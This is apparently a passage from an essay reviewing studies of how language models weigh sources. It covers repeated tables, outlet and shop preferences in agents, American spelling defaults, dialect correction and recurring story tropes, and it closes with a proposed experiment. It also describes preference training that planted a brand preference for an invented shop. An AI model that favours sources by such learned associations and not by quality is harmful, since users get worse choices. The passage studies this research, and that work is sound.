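They also tried strings that were correct guides only 95 per cent of the time. The model absorbed false definitions with the good string more readily than true definitions with the bad one, so a string's past reliability mattered more than whether the definition was true. The effects were small, however, and on one test a string new to the model did better than the reliable one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that a model might similarly learn more from Wikipedia than from 4chan, but they worked only with toy data.

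More recent studies test how trained models handle conflicting sources. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two tables that disagreed about an invented person, building or event. They attributed the tables to invented sources and measured how far each attribution shifted the model's answer. Overall, the models favoured government agencies, then newspapers, and then private individuals and social media accounts. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers.

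Repetition overturned this order. When the researchers printed a social media user's table twice, all 13 models followed it over the government's, although the second copy added no new witness. When a single table carried the names of two social media users, the models mostly stayed with the government. They were responding to repeated words rather than to the number of people who vouched for them. (People are also more inclined to believe a statement they have heard before.)

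Alexander Wan and colleagues reported in 2024 that models judged evidence largely by how closely a web page matched the question. Scientific references and a neutral tone, which an academic might consider, made little difference.

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, used the names of real outlets. In one test, 12 models chose among three articles on each of 3,855 events, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning source. Most of the larger models favoured the left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the labels, the choices shifted with them, and models were more likely to choose a right-leaning article if it carried a left-leaning newspaper's name. According to Schuster and colleagues, Dai and others found in 2025 that an outlet's politics also strongly affects which news articles models cite.

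Some of these preferences are sensible, and a good librarian would largely share them. Khan and colleagues found that models recommending papers chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96 per cent of the time when its name was attached to medical research, but 19 per cent of the time when it was attached to computer vision research.

The team also tested whether frequency could explain the ranking of news outlets. It counted the documents in ten pretraining corpora that mentioned an outlet together with the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News had a high count but a low rank, while the BBC and CNN had low counts and high ranks. Frequency alone therefore doesn't explain the ranking. The training text could still be the cause, because many of the documents that mention Fox News with the phrase may be complaints, and the count doesn't separate criticism from praise.

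### A shop called Kelto

The best evidence that developers' data can create trust in a source comes from online shopping. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) studied 12 models working as agents that searched the live web for products, hotels and academic papers and chose among the results. They compared items that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position on the page. All 12 models favoured Walmart, but only two favoured Target, a similar shop.

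These preferences could outweigh quality. The researchers looked at pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other and the model chose only one. If the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a disfavoured site, the model typically chose the worse item 68 per cent of the time. When the sites were swapped, it did so 2 per cent of the time.

To find out how a preference might arise, Song and colleagues invented pairs of shops, such as Kelto and Varnis, and gave three small models preference training on 5,000 pairs of products. The winning answer always chose the product that better fitted the request. In one version of the data, the better product came from Kelto 80 per cent of the time. When the models trained on this version were then offered two equally good products, they chose the one from the favoured shop 70 to 75 per cent of the time. The models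 split their choices almost evenly if each shop had had the better product half the time in training, and mostly avoided Kelto if it had had the better product only 20 per cent of the time.

Both shops appeared in every comparison, so neither name became more familiar than the other. The preference could only have come from the favoured name's association with winning answers. In Leavis's terms, that name had become paper money, which the models accepted without checking for gold. The researchers could also remove an existing preference. When products were equally good, the three models initially chose Amazon over its rivals 54 to 63 per cent of the time. Training on balanced data reduced this to about 50 per cent.

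This experiment shows that preference data affects how much a model trusts a source, though it tested only small models and shops. The BBC's standing may have the same origin, but that is an inference. In one observation that supports it, Khan and colleagues found that two models built on the same version of Llama, but with different post-training, had markedly different preferences. There is much less evidence that quality filters have this effect, because none of these studies varied the filter.

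### The default manner

The origin of the student's missing *u* is fairly well documented. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) compiled 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and searched for them in six pretraining corpora and 21 public post-training datasets. American forms were more common in every one. They also built a program that classifies a passage as American or British by comparing its short word sequences with those in American and British books. It correctly classified about 93 per cent of news articles from the two countries.

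They then had ten models answer questions in about 50 words, asking for either English or British English. The table shows, for five of the models, the share of answers that the program classified as American.

| Model | Factual questions, "English" | Factual questions, "British English" | Everyday questions, "English" | Everyday questions, "British English" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 45% | 77% | 35% |
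| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 42% | 73% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75% | 42% | 73% | 40% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 47% | 69% | 30% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 74% | 70% | 73% | 67% |

The program has to put every answer in one class or the other, so some "American" answers may be neutral. Even so, asking for British English shifted the larger models only part of the way toward it. StableLM, which comes from a British company, hardly shifted. It is by far the smallest of the five, which may be the main reason, but it also splits the test words into the same tokens as GPT-4. A developer who reuses another company's tools can also inherit that company's conventions.

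By the program's measure, between 72 and 80 per cent of the text in the six pretraining corpora was American, close to the share in the models' default answers. Frequency alone could therefore explain most of this tendency. Post-training may add to it, because British versions of sentences became harder to predict relative to American ones after post-training in all five model families that Nayeem and Rafiei compared. The researchers point out that only a controlled experiment could show that post-training was the cause.

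American spellings such as "honor" are a minor issue for British readers, but a model's default matters more when the two varieties of English differ in prestige. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English (2026)* reports that six open models favoured Standard American English even when the user was writing in African American English, and that grammatical features triggered this preference most strongly. Many people would dislike a chatbot that imitated their dialect, and the imitation could easily turn into mockery, so a reply in standard English is not necessarily a slight. But a model that removes the dialect from someone's story while editing it has treated that dialect as a mistake.

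Other work suggests that models associate African American English with low status. In 2024 Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models matched its speakers with less prestigious jobs than speakers of Standard American English. The models had learned both the standard dialect and the social advantage it brings, which is consistent with Bourdieu's account of language.

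A small amount of selected text may influence a model's fiction more than all the rest of its training data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four models and found that 88 per cent contained at least one of the same 11 words, such as "Elias" and "lighthouse". These words are uncommon in published literature and in pretraining data, so their overall frequency can't explain the pattern. They do occur in preference data that current models were probably trained on, although lighthouse stories are a minority even there. This is the clearest case of a model's style differing from most of its training data, but Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain a model to confirm the likely source of the words.

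### Asking for something else

Vague instructions do little to change these defaults. Asking for a "global" canon added a handful of authors. When Khan and colleagues told models not to be biased towards any news source, the preference barely changed and sometimes grew. Song and colleagues told models that a shop's web address had no relation to its prices, and the models' choices changed by at most about one percentage point.

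Specific information works better. When the same team added an identical price to both products, all five models tested chose the favoured shop 3 to 28 points less often. Telling the models that the disfavoured shop was usually cheap lowered that rate by 7 to 23 points. Khan and colleagues found that one small GPT model chose the cheapest seller 48 per cent of the time by default and 70 per cent when told to put price first. A reader who wants something other than *Pride and Prejudice* would probably do better to ask for Nigerian novels of the 1960s than for diversity, but she has to know that such novels exist.

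Retrieval, in which a program finds documents and puts them in front of the model, can supply what the reader doesn't know to ask for. It also makes the model rely less on memorised favourites, because it no longer has to answer from memory. But the model has preferences among the retrieved sources too, and it may give a claim too much weight when a search returns it several times. Retrieval from a collection that a librarian has chosen and cleared of duplicates would avoid some of these problems. The librarian would then do much of the selecting that the developer did before.

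Further training is more dependable than either. Schuster and colleagues trained a small Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and instructed it to consider how credible the sources were. Together these steps cut the effect of repetition by almost 80 per cent and preserved most of the model's original preferences. For dialect, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* found that steering a model's internal activity worked better than prompting. Ordinary users can't retrain or steer a commercial model in these ways, so in practice the company controls the default.

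### Separating selection from frequency

The effects of selection and frequency are hard to separate because developers select texts largely by changing how often they appear in the training data. Repeating Wikipedia several times, for example, increases a model's exposure to every author who has an article there. An experiment therefore has to test whether selection gives a work any authority beyond what it gains from the extra mentions.

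Without training a model, researchers could start to test whether Olmo 3's developers altered the canon they inherited from the web. They could count how often a few thousand novelists are each mentioned in the raw web pages behind Olmo 3's corpus, and again in the text that the developers kept and repeated. Some novelists would rank higher in one count than in the other. If the model's own ranking of those novelists followed the second count, the developers would have altered the canon. If nearly all the novelists ranked the same in both counts, the developers would have passed on the web's favourites.

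A causal test needs novelists nobody has heard of. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison (2026)* is a useful precedent because it deliberately varies how often each name appears in a model's training text. It notes that larger countries tend to appear more often in training text, so a model can guess which of two countries is larger by picking the one that appeared more often. A model might use the same shortcut for novelists and rank the most frequently mentioned one as the greatest.

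To test what a model treats as authoritative, researchers could invent 400 novelists and mention half of them in a thousand documents each and the other half in fifty each. Within each half, some novelists would appear only in pages that a quality filter scores highly, and the others only in pages that it scores poorly, with the same facts and the same amount of praise in both. Each novelist could also have a harmless habit of style, such as a favourite conjunction. The researchers would then pretrain a model on a corpus that includes all these documents, whatever their scores.

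They could then ask the model to name great novelists, to choose between two novelists' conflicting accounts of an event, and to write a story. If the model always favored the novelists who appeared most often, whatever kind of page they were on, frequency would be enough to explain authority. If it favored novelists from high-scoring pages over equally frequent ones from low-scoring pages, it would have learned to defer to the kind of writing that filters score highly.

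A last stage could repeat the Kelto experiment using preference data in which one group of novelists appears in the winning answer 80 per cent of the time. Based on the experiments with invented shops and nonsense names, I expect this stage would have a large effect and the type of page would have a small one.
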